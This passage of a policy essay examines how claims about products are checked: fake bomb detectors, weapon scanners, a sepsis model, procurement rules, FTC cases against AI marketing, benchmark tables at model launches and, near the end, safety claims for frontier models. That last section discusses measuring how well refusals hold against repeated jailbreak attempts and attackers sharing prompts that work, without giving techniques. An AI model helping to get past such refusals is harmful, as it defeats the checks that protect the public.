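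The hardest objection to answer is that the organisers have a reason not to look closely at an exhibit that makes the country look good. The ministry in New Delhi was responsible for the expo, wanted it to show Indian technology at its best, and had posted the robot dog on its own account. The engineers who review the papers should therefore come from outside the ministry, and their list should go to the press office and the broadcaster at the same time, so that nobody can quietly add a favourite.

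## Claims made to public and institutional buyers

A false claim at an exhibition may embarrass a minister, but when a government, school or hospital buys a product because of a false claim, people come to depend on something that doesn't do its job, often under a contract that runs for years. Many buyers of weapon scanners, a sepsis warning model and fake bomb detectors didn't test what they bought, or ran trials that couldn't show whether it worked.

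### The bomb detectors that detected nothing

The ADE 651 was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle. Its British maker, Jim McCormick, claimed it could detect explosives and drugs from far away and ran on the user's static electricity. The user inserted a card to search for a particular substance. Iraq's government reportedly spent £52 million on the devices, and guards used them at checkpoints.

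The device did well in demonstrations for buyers. A slight tilt of the wrist swings the antenna, and an operator who knows where the explosive is can tilt the handle without meaning to. Even an honest operator could therefore convince himself and his audience that it worked.

To rule this out, a tester only has to ensure that nobody in the room knows where the explosive is. Thailand's government did so in February 2010 with the GT200, a similar device that another British company sold for up to £22,000. The test needed only four boxes and a small amount of explosive, which testers hid in one of the boxes for each of 20 trials. The operators found it four times, and someone guessing would have found it five times on average. A buyer who set the pass mark at 10 out of 20 would pass a guesser in about one of every 70 such tests, and would almost never fail a detector that works nine times in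 ten.

British officials helped to sell the GT200. Soldiers from an army export team demonstrated it at trade fairs, and diplomats introduced its maker to foreign buyers. They did this although a government scientist had tested a similar device in 2001 and warned that it didn't work. A buyer abroad could reasonably have taken a British soldier's demonstration as a sign that the British army had tested the product.

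In 2013 English courts sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, to seven. Nobody knows how many people died because guards trusted the ADE 651 and let a bomb through a checkpoint. Some Iraqi checkpoints still used it in July 2016, when a bomb in Baghdad killed more than 300 people and the prime minister ordered the device withdrawn. The Iraqi general responsible for bomb disposal had defended the device against American criticism, and later went to prison for taking bribes from McCormick. An official who takes bribes from a seller has no reason to want a blind test, so the people who choose a product shouldn't also control its testing.

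### Weapon scanners in schools and on the subway

Evolv's scanners detect many weapons, so a buyer can't expose their weaknesses with a simple test. According to the FTC, the company told schools that the scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. By late 2024 the scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states, usually under multi-year contracts.

Schools that wanted evidence could read a favourable report from a university test centre. In November 2022, the BBC revealed that the public version left out that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 passes. Days earlier, a pupil had been stabbed in a school district that had spent nearly $4 million on the scanners. The district later replaced them with ordinary metal detectors.

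New York City ran its own trial at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. At a station with 10,000 passengers a day, that false-alarm rate of 4.3% would mean about 430 needless searches a day. Nobody knows whether any passenger was carrying a gun, though *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims* treats the absence of guns as a failure to detect them. The police could have sent plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns. Without that test, the trial could show how often the scanners raised false alarms but not how often they missed guns. Evolv's chief executive had already called subways "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway.

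The FTC's November 2024 settlement with Evolv let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. GovTech's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reported that the settlement included no fine or refund and that Evolv denied wrongdoing. In April 2026, however, Evolv agreed to pay investors $15 million over allegations that it had misled the market about its product, testing, contracts and accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The investors estimated that this was about 9% of the most they could have won.

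Evolv's business has kept growing, with 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In June, its bag scanner received a designation that its walk-through scanner already held under the SAFETY Act, a law that limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products if there is an attack (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security considers evidence of effectiveness before granting a designation, but the designation doesn't show how many knives the scanner will miss at a school's entrance.

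### A sepsis model that hospitals took on trust

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

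Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

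*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports that the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 flags were right, about one in eight. Checking the other 6,128 for ten minutes each would have taken staff about 1,000 hours over ten months. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated in time, the patients for whom a warning is most useful.

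The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains how Epic calculated its figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. It could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. The Michigan team discarded scores from after that point.

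Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would have suited doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced wasted work but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds. But one hospital's result didn't show how the model would perform elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, as good as Epic said.

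In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It performed better than the old version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

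Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. The model scored every adult patient for five and a half months, but doctors did not see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three accepted definitions of sepsis. A vendor could honestly quote any of them. Most of the patients went home from the emergency department, and these patients are easy to classify. Under the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through that department.

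Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. But the silent trial gave the hospital group a result on its own patients before any doctor relied on the software, which the early adopters did not have.

### What buyers must now do

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set the main rules for American federal agencies. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to test the systems that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since the end of September 2025. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble the data in actual use and be inaccessible to the vendor. Contracts must allow regular re-checks, for example every quarter, and vendors must give the agency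 the access and time to do them.

A hospital that followed these rules in 2018 would probably have caught the sepsis model's weakness. But the word "practicable" gives each agency a lot of discretion, and an agency may let the vendor run the tests if it monitors them closely and demands detailed results. The memorandum encourages but does not require agencies to make a new version meet a performance standard before it replaces the old one. It also exempts national security systems and ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

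The second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was issued in December 2025 and covers large language models. It requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it relies mostly on documents from vendors. Vendors must supply a use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. Agencies can ask for more, including the results and methods of bias tests, but they don't have to run any tests. They should make the requirements material to payment, so that a vendor who refuses to fix a breach can lose the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its purchasing staff in May 2026. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office renews them.

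The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, has added a standard contract clause. It issued the clause as a departure from the usual purchasing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). This is better than notice alone, because a buyer who knows only the date of a change can't tell whether the software will still work afterwards.

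Vendors had objected to earlier drafts of the GSA's AI clause. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those objecting to the principles on bias and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

American states do much less. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% of all provisions covered transparency, and 2.4% covered fairness and accountability. These shares count provisions rather than contracts and don't measure how useful each provision is, so they can't show how many states could enforce a performance claim. Some of the contracts run for ten years or more, and a state must go without any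 terms it forgot to request until the contract ends. San José and Colorado sort purchases by risk and review the riskier ones more closely. The federation recommends that other states copy them and demand a fact sheet from every AI vendor.

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has tied the level of checking to the stakes. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the lowest level don't need review by an outside expert, those at the middle two need review by at least one qualified expert, and those at the highest need at least two. The department publishes the review or a plain summary before the system is used. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it for audits and investigations. The questionnaire is the weak point because the department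 that wants the software also scores its risk. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can object to a score that looks too low.

### Three checks along a purchase

A buyer can use each kind of check at the stage where it costs least.

| Stage | Check | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | Each vendor declares its performance figures, version and settings. | The declaration becomes a warranty that overrides the vendor's standard terms. |
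| Shortlist | Experts read the evidence behind the declarations. | The vendor supplies full test records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. |
| Selection | The buyer tests the shortlisted products blind on its own data. | The vendor can't see the answers or restrict how the buyer shares the results. |
| Delivery | The installed product has to pass an acceptance test. | The buyer pays only after a pass. |
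| Updates | The buyer compares the new version with the old. | The vendor gives notice and access to both versions, and restores the old one if the new one does worse. |

A warranty is a promise that gives the buyer a remedy if it turns out to be false. Without one, a vendor can advertise 99% accuracy without guaranteeing it in the contract. A warranty doesn't ensure that the figure is true, as the Pentagon's experience with contractors' cybersecurity scores suggests, but it gives honest vendors a reason to bid figures they can meet.

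The invented health authority is ready to buy software that picks out urgent referral letters. The contract is worth €1.2 million over three years, and a false claim would cost the authority and its patients €3 million. The authority asks bidders to warrant that their software misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent letters and flags at most 10 in 100 routine ones. One of the six interested vendors drops out after reading the warranty.

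An engineer and a doctor spend two days on each of the five remaining files, at a total cost of about €12,000. They reject two bidders. One tested its software on letters it had also used for training, and the other tested a version it no longer sells.

The authority then tests the three remaining products on 20,000 recent letters, 2,000 of them urgent. Two doctors have each labelled every letter beforehand. At a minute per letter for each doctor and €75 an hour, the labelling costs about €50,000, and the same labels are used for all three products. The staff who score the results know the products only as A, B and C. To pass, a product must miss no more than 12 urgent letters, for the reasons given under independent testing, and flag no more than 1,800 routine ones as urgent.

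| Product | Urgent letters missed, of 2,000 | Routine letters flagged, of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1,530 |
| B | 11 | 990 |
| C | 31 | 720 |

C fails. It might have passed at a more sensitive setting, but its vendor had fixed the setting in the bid.

B's three extra misses are only weak evidence that A is safer. Both missed the same five letters, A alone missed three more, and B alone missed six more. Only the nine letters on which they differ can show which is better. If the two were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to miss each of those nine, and a split of 6–3 or more uneven would occur about half the time. The difference in routine letters is far too large to be luck, and A would give staff 540 more letters to check for every 20,000, so the authority chooses B.

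B must also pass a test once the vendor has connected it to the hospital's post. For four weeks it sorts every incoming letter, about 6,000 in total, while staff work as before without seeing its answers. Around 600 of the letters are urgent, and B passes if it misses no more than six of them. If B is as good as it was in the comparison, it has about a 95% chance of passing. An installation that misses 2 in 100 urgent letters, perhaps because a scanner cuts off the last page, has less than a 5% chance. Labelling the letters costs another €15,000.

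The authority pays nothing until B passes. If B fails, the vendor has 30 days to fix the fault and pays for one retest on new letters. If B fails again, the authority can cancel without charge and turn to A. If the vendor breaches the warranty after acceptance, the authority is entitled to a refund of that quarter's fee, and after a second breach it can leave the contract.

Re-testing an update takes much less of the doctors' time. The authority runs the old and new versions on a month of new letters, and the doctors read only the letters that the two versions sort differently, because the rest can't show which version is better. If the versions disagree on 150 letters, two doctors can read them in two and a half hours each. The comparison won't show whether both versions have got worse because the letters have changed, so the authority also needs a full check once a year.

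The three checks before full use together cost €77,000, or about 6% of the contract. On the assumptions used earlier for this authority, relying on the declaration alone has an expected loss of €270,000. If the checks together miss 20% of false claims, the expected loss from those claims is €60,000, which brings the total to €137,000 including the checks. For a €20,000 contract with little at stake, the same checks would cost more than the contract itself, so a buyer could settle for a warranty, a short free trial and the right to cancel.

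### Small vendors, delay and repeated tests

A start-up may not be able to spare two engineers for a month of trials, or survive on no income until the acceptance test. So some demands from buyers, especially unlimited refunds and expensive insurance, favour large vendors. But the blind comparison costs a vendor little, because the buyer supplies the letters and pays the doctors. It may even help an unknown company, since a buyer who doesn't test will tend to choose a familiar name. Hospitals that took Epic's sepsis model, for example, already used Epic's record system. The authority could help small vendors compete by paying each shortlisted bidder a fixed fee for its time and capping refunds at the contract price.

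The terms a buyer can get also depend on its bargaining power. GSA can insist on test access because it buys for the federal government, and Zava doesn't assume that a private buyer could get the same terms. A single clinic probably can't make a large AI company hold back an update, so it may have to buy through a reseller that will promise a fixed version, or buy jointly with other clinics.

Withholding B's answers during the four-week acceptance test can harm patients. Suppose staff who sort letters by hand miss 3 in 100 urgent ones. They will miss about 18 during the test. If B is good, it would miss only about three, so about 15 patients would wait unnecessarily. The authority can avoid most of this harm by having staff record their own decision on each letter before they see B's answer. Staff can then catch urgent letters they missed, and the authority still gets a clean comparison.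 This works only where the software adds warnings. If it rejects applications or cancels appointments, the authority should keep its answers hidden until it passes the test.

A product may also be outdated by the time a long evaluation produces results. Mass General Brigham's silent trial finished in August 2024, and the results appeared in April 2026. A research paper needs that time for analysis and review, but a buyer can set the pass mark in advance and decide within days of the last letter.

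The complaint about repetition has the strongest numerical support. If ten health authorities each run the full comparison, they spend €500,000 in total to learn roughly the same thing. If one runs it for all of them and each then does its own acceptance test, the total is €200,000. NIST's face recognition tests already serve as a shared comparison. Acceptance tests still have to be local because, in the sepsis studies, the same model needed very different settings in different hospitals.

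Sharing test results also requires permission and a place to put them. Vought's April memorandum bars contracts that would stop an agency from disclosing internally how a vendor tests or what the tests found. It also directed GSA to build an online library of purchasing tools and contract language, but only federal agencies can use it, which excludes states, schools and hospitals. Buyers could instead keep a common register that lists the product, version, settings, test method and result, including failures. Vendors should be able to add a reply and report a fixed version, because a failure recorded two years ago may have since been fixed.

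Officials would have to consult the register before signing. When the US Navy tested another handheld bomb detector, the Sniffex, it didn't react as two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives passed within 20 feet. The Navy's team concluded that the detector did not work, but the US military still bought eight for $50,000.

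## Claims made in marketing

A health authority can test software before it signs a contract, but someone who pays $49 a month for an app usually has only the advertisement to judge it by.

### Evidence before the advertisement

American advertisers must have evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement that a factual claim implies the advertiser has grounds for it. An advertiser without grounds therefore breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, though the agency will often decide not to sue in that case.

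An advertiser who says "tests prove" a claim needs tests that prove it. If an advertisement doesn't mention evidence, the advertiser still needs a "reasonable basis" for its claims. How much evidence is enough depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. These factors resemble the formula for choosing a check, but they also include what buyers lose when a true claim is left out.

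For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In its orders, the FTC defines this as tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and judged objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition sets no sample size or pass mark. According to the FTC's answers to advertisers' common questions, letters from happy customers usually aren't enough, and a money-back guarantee is no substitute for proof.

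Mere praise, which lawyers call puffery, needs no proof. The FTC gives less attention to claims that people can judge for themselves, and its example is "ABC Cola tastes great." "Our most delightful assistant yet" is similar, while "98% accurate" is an objective claim. "State of the art" sounds like praise on a poster, but next to a table of scores most readers would take it to mean that the product ranked first. The FTC considers what a reasonable person would conclude from the whole advertisement, including what it implies.

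FTC staff can't approve advertisements in advance. They rely partly on complaints from customers and competitors, so they usually act after people have paid. Advertising agencies are supposed to check the evidence independently before an advertisement runs, but they have a conflict of interest because the advertiser is their client.

In Britain, the advertising industry's code similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. Clearcast, a company set up by commercial broadcasters, reads scripts for television advertisements and asks for the evidence before they air. Most online advertisements get no such review. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds, can have them withdrawn after a complaint but can't fine anyone. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority, a government regulator, has been able to fine companies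 up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard had written a text. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, Workado did not build or train the model behind the product. It used RoBERTa-academic-detector, a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text. They also published much worse results for other kinds of text. Workado ran no tests of its own.

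The FTC announced that independent testing had found Workado's product just 53% accurate on general text, and an official compared it to a coin toss. But according to the complaint, 53.2% was the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model caught. Its best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text was 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of each kind, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts as human, while a coin toss would have identified half. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the students who had built the model. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, but the FTC's press release carelessly reported the share of AI-written text caught as the model's accuracy.

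The difference affects how large a test a buyer needs. The 20-text test described under independent testing would expose a detector that guesses at random, but one that is right 74.5% of the time would still get at least 17 of 20 texts right about one time in five. With 50 texts and a pass mark of 45, the 74.5% detector would pass only about 6 times in 1,000, while one that is right 98% of the time would almost always pass. A document reviewer could have skipped the test, since the model's name and its developers' published results revealed the problem.

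The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 lasts 20 years. Workado may not claim that any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep its test data, along with records of where the data came from, how it kept training and test data apart and why the data suits the expected uses. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, report to the FTC on its compliance and email its subscribers about the settlement.

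Workado didn't have to pay anything, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising pointed out. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, though it can seek up to $53,088 for each later violation of the order. The advertisements ran for about 19 months, and the final order came 14 months after they stopped. A company that considered only money would have had little reason to check the number it advertised.

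Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testing, and one also wanted the results posted on the company's website. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. It had apparently considered a similar posting requirement, since the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence within a day of making a claim. Neither the draft order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final one includes this duty, though both still mention it by title.

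### Faces without bias and shopping without people

IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for home security systems, advertised "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The FTC didn't have to show that the software was biased, which would have required large tests and an argument about what bias means. No company could prove the claim, even with excellent software, because a test can only set an upper limit on how large the difference between groups might be. A company could support a narrower claim, such as that error rates for men and women differed by less than half a percentage point in a named test.

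Checkers could compare IntelliVision's other claims with records. The company said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images. It also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but in NIST's public test results, the algorithm it had submitted wasn't among the top 100 in December 2023, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The FTC's final order allows the company to make such claims only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them.

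False claims to investors can lead to criminal charges. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, and the SEC sued him. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand, and that the rate of automation was effectively zero.

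An investor who tried the app would have seen the purchase go through. To find the workers, someone had to compare orders with the company's payments to contractors, as TÜV's auditors could have compared the number of implants PIP made with the amount of gel it bought. Prosecutors must also prove that Saniger meant to deceive, whereas the FTC only has to show that an advertiser lacked evidence.

### Enforcement in 2026

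The FTC brought thirteen cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. The thirteenth was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which had sold an "Active Listening" service to small companies. The firms said the service used AI to pick up conversations through people's phones and other devices, with consent, and to target advertisements based on what was said. The FTC alleged that they collected no voice data and instead resold email lists at a large markup. A customer could have asked to see the consent records.

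In August, the FTC (2026) made the orders final, and the three firms agreed to pay $930,000. DLA Piper explains that without a settlement, the agency would have needed a final order and then a second lawsuit to get any money. The sums are larger in cases about promised income. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business opportunities built on conversational AI.

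In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because the complaint didn't allege that the company had deceived anyone or knew its customers would. The administration had told the agency in July 2025 to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation. The Workado order became final a month after that instruction, so the evidence rule seems safe for now.

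In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the law on deception to the output of AI models, without creating new legal duties. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal treats AI companies' marketing as a promise that their models are meant to give the best and most accurate answer. A company that secretly steered its model towards some other goal could then be deceiving its customers. Ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as deception, but DiResta notes that a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its model is wrong.

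The part about error rates follows from the existing rule. The part about steering would be much harder to enforce, because a tester can show that an answer is wrong but not why. To find out why, the FTC would need training instructions and other internal records. On disputed subjects, it would also have to decide which answer is accurate. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. These objections are much weaker against a claim like Workado's, because anyone can count the errors.

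### Model launches as advertisements

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's test scores with those of rivals. The laboratory is making objective claims to potential buyers, though few readers would call the table an advertisement.

The size of a model's lead over a rival depends on how it is measured. For example, a launch table might show a new model scoring 40% on a test of freelance projects and its rival scoring 20%, while an outside tester's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives them 155 and 150.

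The laboratory and the outside tester agree on the order, but not on how big the lead looks. Twice the score on freelance projects looks like a huge advantage, while a five-point lead on the index is only about four months of progress if the record rises by about 15 points a year. Both results can be true, because a small gain in general ability may be enough to finish many more freelance projects.

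How good a model looks also depends on which rivals it is compared with. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its table of 15 benchmarks included one model from OpenAI and one from Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A rival that a laboratory leaves out of its table, or that comes out a week later, may be just as good. A company with thousands of coding tasks might sensibly pick the third-place model if that model does them about as well at half the cost.

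The amount of reasoning effort a model is set to use can change which model ranks higher. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Fable 5, lists five effort levels, from low to max. More effort generally means better answers, higher costs and longer waits. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks at high effort for $1 per task and 66% at maximum effort for $5 per task, while model B solves 63% at high effort for $1 per task. A's maker can truthfully advertise 66% against 63% by using A's score at maximum effort, and B's maker can truthfully advertise 63% against 60% by comparing both models at high effort.

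The number of attempts can change a score even more. A model that solves a task 40% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent tries 87% of the time. A laboratory can also enter a special version of its model on a leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4.

The "highest" score may also be low. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the model beat all other leading models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming, "even at medium effort". That is a stronger claim than winning at maximum effort. But according to The Decoder, the score was 29.3%, so the model failed about seven tasks in ten.

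Safeguards make AI models harder for outsiders to test. When Fable 5's safeguards were triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's launch table marked the scores this lowered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model for this reason, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark was 100%. Testers who didn't notice would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

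Counting blocked tasks as failures can also exaggerate progress. Vellum, a software company, points out that Fable 5.1 roughly doubled Fable 5's score on a test of business tasks partly because Fable 5 had scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. If a model can solve 24% of tasks but its safeguards block a third of all tasks at random, it scores 16%. Removing the blocks raises its score by half, though the model is no more capable.

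Outside testers can also have ties to the companies whose systems they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems, which Epoch disclosed only in December 2024. Readers should ask who paid for an outside test as well as who ran it.

### Three checks for advertisements

These checks would add to the existing rule that advertisers need evidence.

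| Claim | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, such as "98% accurate" | The company publishes an evidence file and links to it from the advertisement. | The same day |
| Any claim about health, safety or legal rights | A specialist with no tie to the company reviews the evidence. | Before publication, within ten working days |
| "Better than" a rival, or any claim whose failure could injure someone | An independent tester runs the product, and the rival if there is one. | Before the company makes the claim |

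The evidence file adapts the records that the FTC makes Workado keep, and makes the main ones public. It should give the exact claim, the version, who ran the test, the source of the test data, the full results and any known evidence against the claim. An honest file for Workado's detector would have fitted into a few lines:

- Claim: 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts.
- Model: RoBERTa-academic-detector, built and tested by students in Norway.
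- Other text: at best 74.5% accuracy, with 53.2% of AI-written text caught.
- Not tested: text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

Nobody at Workado could have filled in this file and still printed the slogan in good faith. For a model launch, the file should also list the effort level, the number of attempts, the cost per task, the tools allowed, how often safeguards intervened, and the version and settings of each rival model, though the test questions can stay secret.

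A company that calls its product a "robot lawyer", as DoNotPay did before the FTC acted against it, makes a claim about legal rights. A lawyer reviewing that claim would ask to see the documents the software produced and ask whether anyone qualified had assessed them. The reviewer should come from a list kept by a standards body funded by a levy on advertising, so that advertisers can't pick a lenient one. Search engines and social networks could ask for proof of review before they run the advertisement, as British broadcasters do.

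The independent tester should use ordinary customer accounts and report each product at its default setting and at equal cost. The resulting claim should include the date and the rival product's version. A laboratory that doesn't want to wait for the test can publish its own scores, labeled as such, but it can't say that its model is the best.

Some claims belong in two rows. A claim that a scanner finds weapons, for example, needs both a review and a test. Had these been required, both would have taken place before schools spent money on Evolv's scanners. Congress would also have to let the FTC fine first offenders. Otherwise, a company could ignore all three checks until it was caught.

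### Free speech, cost and speed

American courts protect truthful advertising, so prior review is the part of the design most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it can delay a true claim. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites health claims for breakfast cereals. It argues that the claims would have done little harm if wrong, while the public gained enormously because competitors began to advertise the health benefits of their food too.

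This is a good reason to keep prior review narrow. But a patient whose app wrongly labels a mole harmless may not see a doctor, which is a much greater risk than eating the wrong cereal. If the reviewer misses the ten-day deadline, the advertisement could run labeled "not yet reviewed". The constitutional risk would also be smaller if publishers and platforms required the review themselves, though this would give a few large platforms a lot of power over what companies can say.

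The evidence file costs a company little if it already has the evidence that the law requires. But if a file is required only for numerical claims, marketers may replace "94% accurate" with "amazingly accurate", which would tell buyers less. The FTC can still demand evidence for an objective claim made in words, but it can't pursue every adjective, so buyers would have to learn to treat a missing number as a warning.

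Independent tests cost more, especially for small companies. A start-up can avoid the cost by describing its product without comparing it to anyone else's, unless a failure could injure someone. Companies that make the same comparison could also share one test.

A test that takes a month may end too late to help buyers if the laboratory replaces its model every few weeks. The laboratory could release the model before the test ends, but should wait for the results before claiming the model is better than a rival. Testers could have results ready on launch day if they got the model early. Laboratories now choose who gets early access and could drop a tester who publishes an unflattering score. Any laboratory that wants to make a comparative claim at launch should therefore have to give every recognised tester early access on the same day.

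## Safety claims about the most capable models

When a laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a safety report alongside a table of test scores. A buyer can rerun some of those tests, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory can check a statement that the model won't help someone build a weapon.

### Why such a claim is hard to check

The statement can mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, that it has the knowledge but refuses, or that filters and staff would stop anyone who got past the refusals. A tester needs different evidence for each meaning.

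Testers mostly use exam questions to find out what a model knows. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about 67%. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. But this score doesn't show whether a beginner could make a nerve agent with the model's help, because the beginner would also need materials, equipment and practice. To measure that, testers would have to give one group of beginners the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute.

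Refusals have to hold against people who keep trying. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a model's refusals and all fail, they can say with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures and share the prompts that work.

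If testers get dangerous help from a model even once, they have proved that the danger exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that they needed more time or better tools. Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model could give people with basic technical training serious help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied stricter safeguards.

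Much of the evidence for safety claims about the most capable models is confidential, so outsiders may learn only that experts tested the model and that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

### Who checks now

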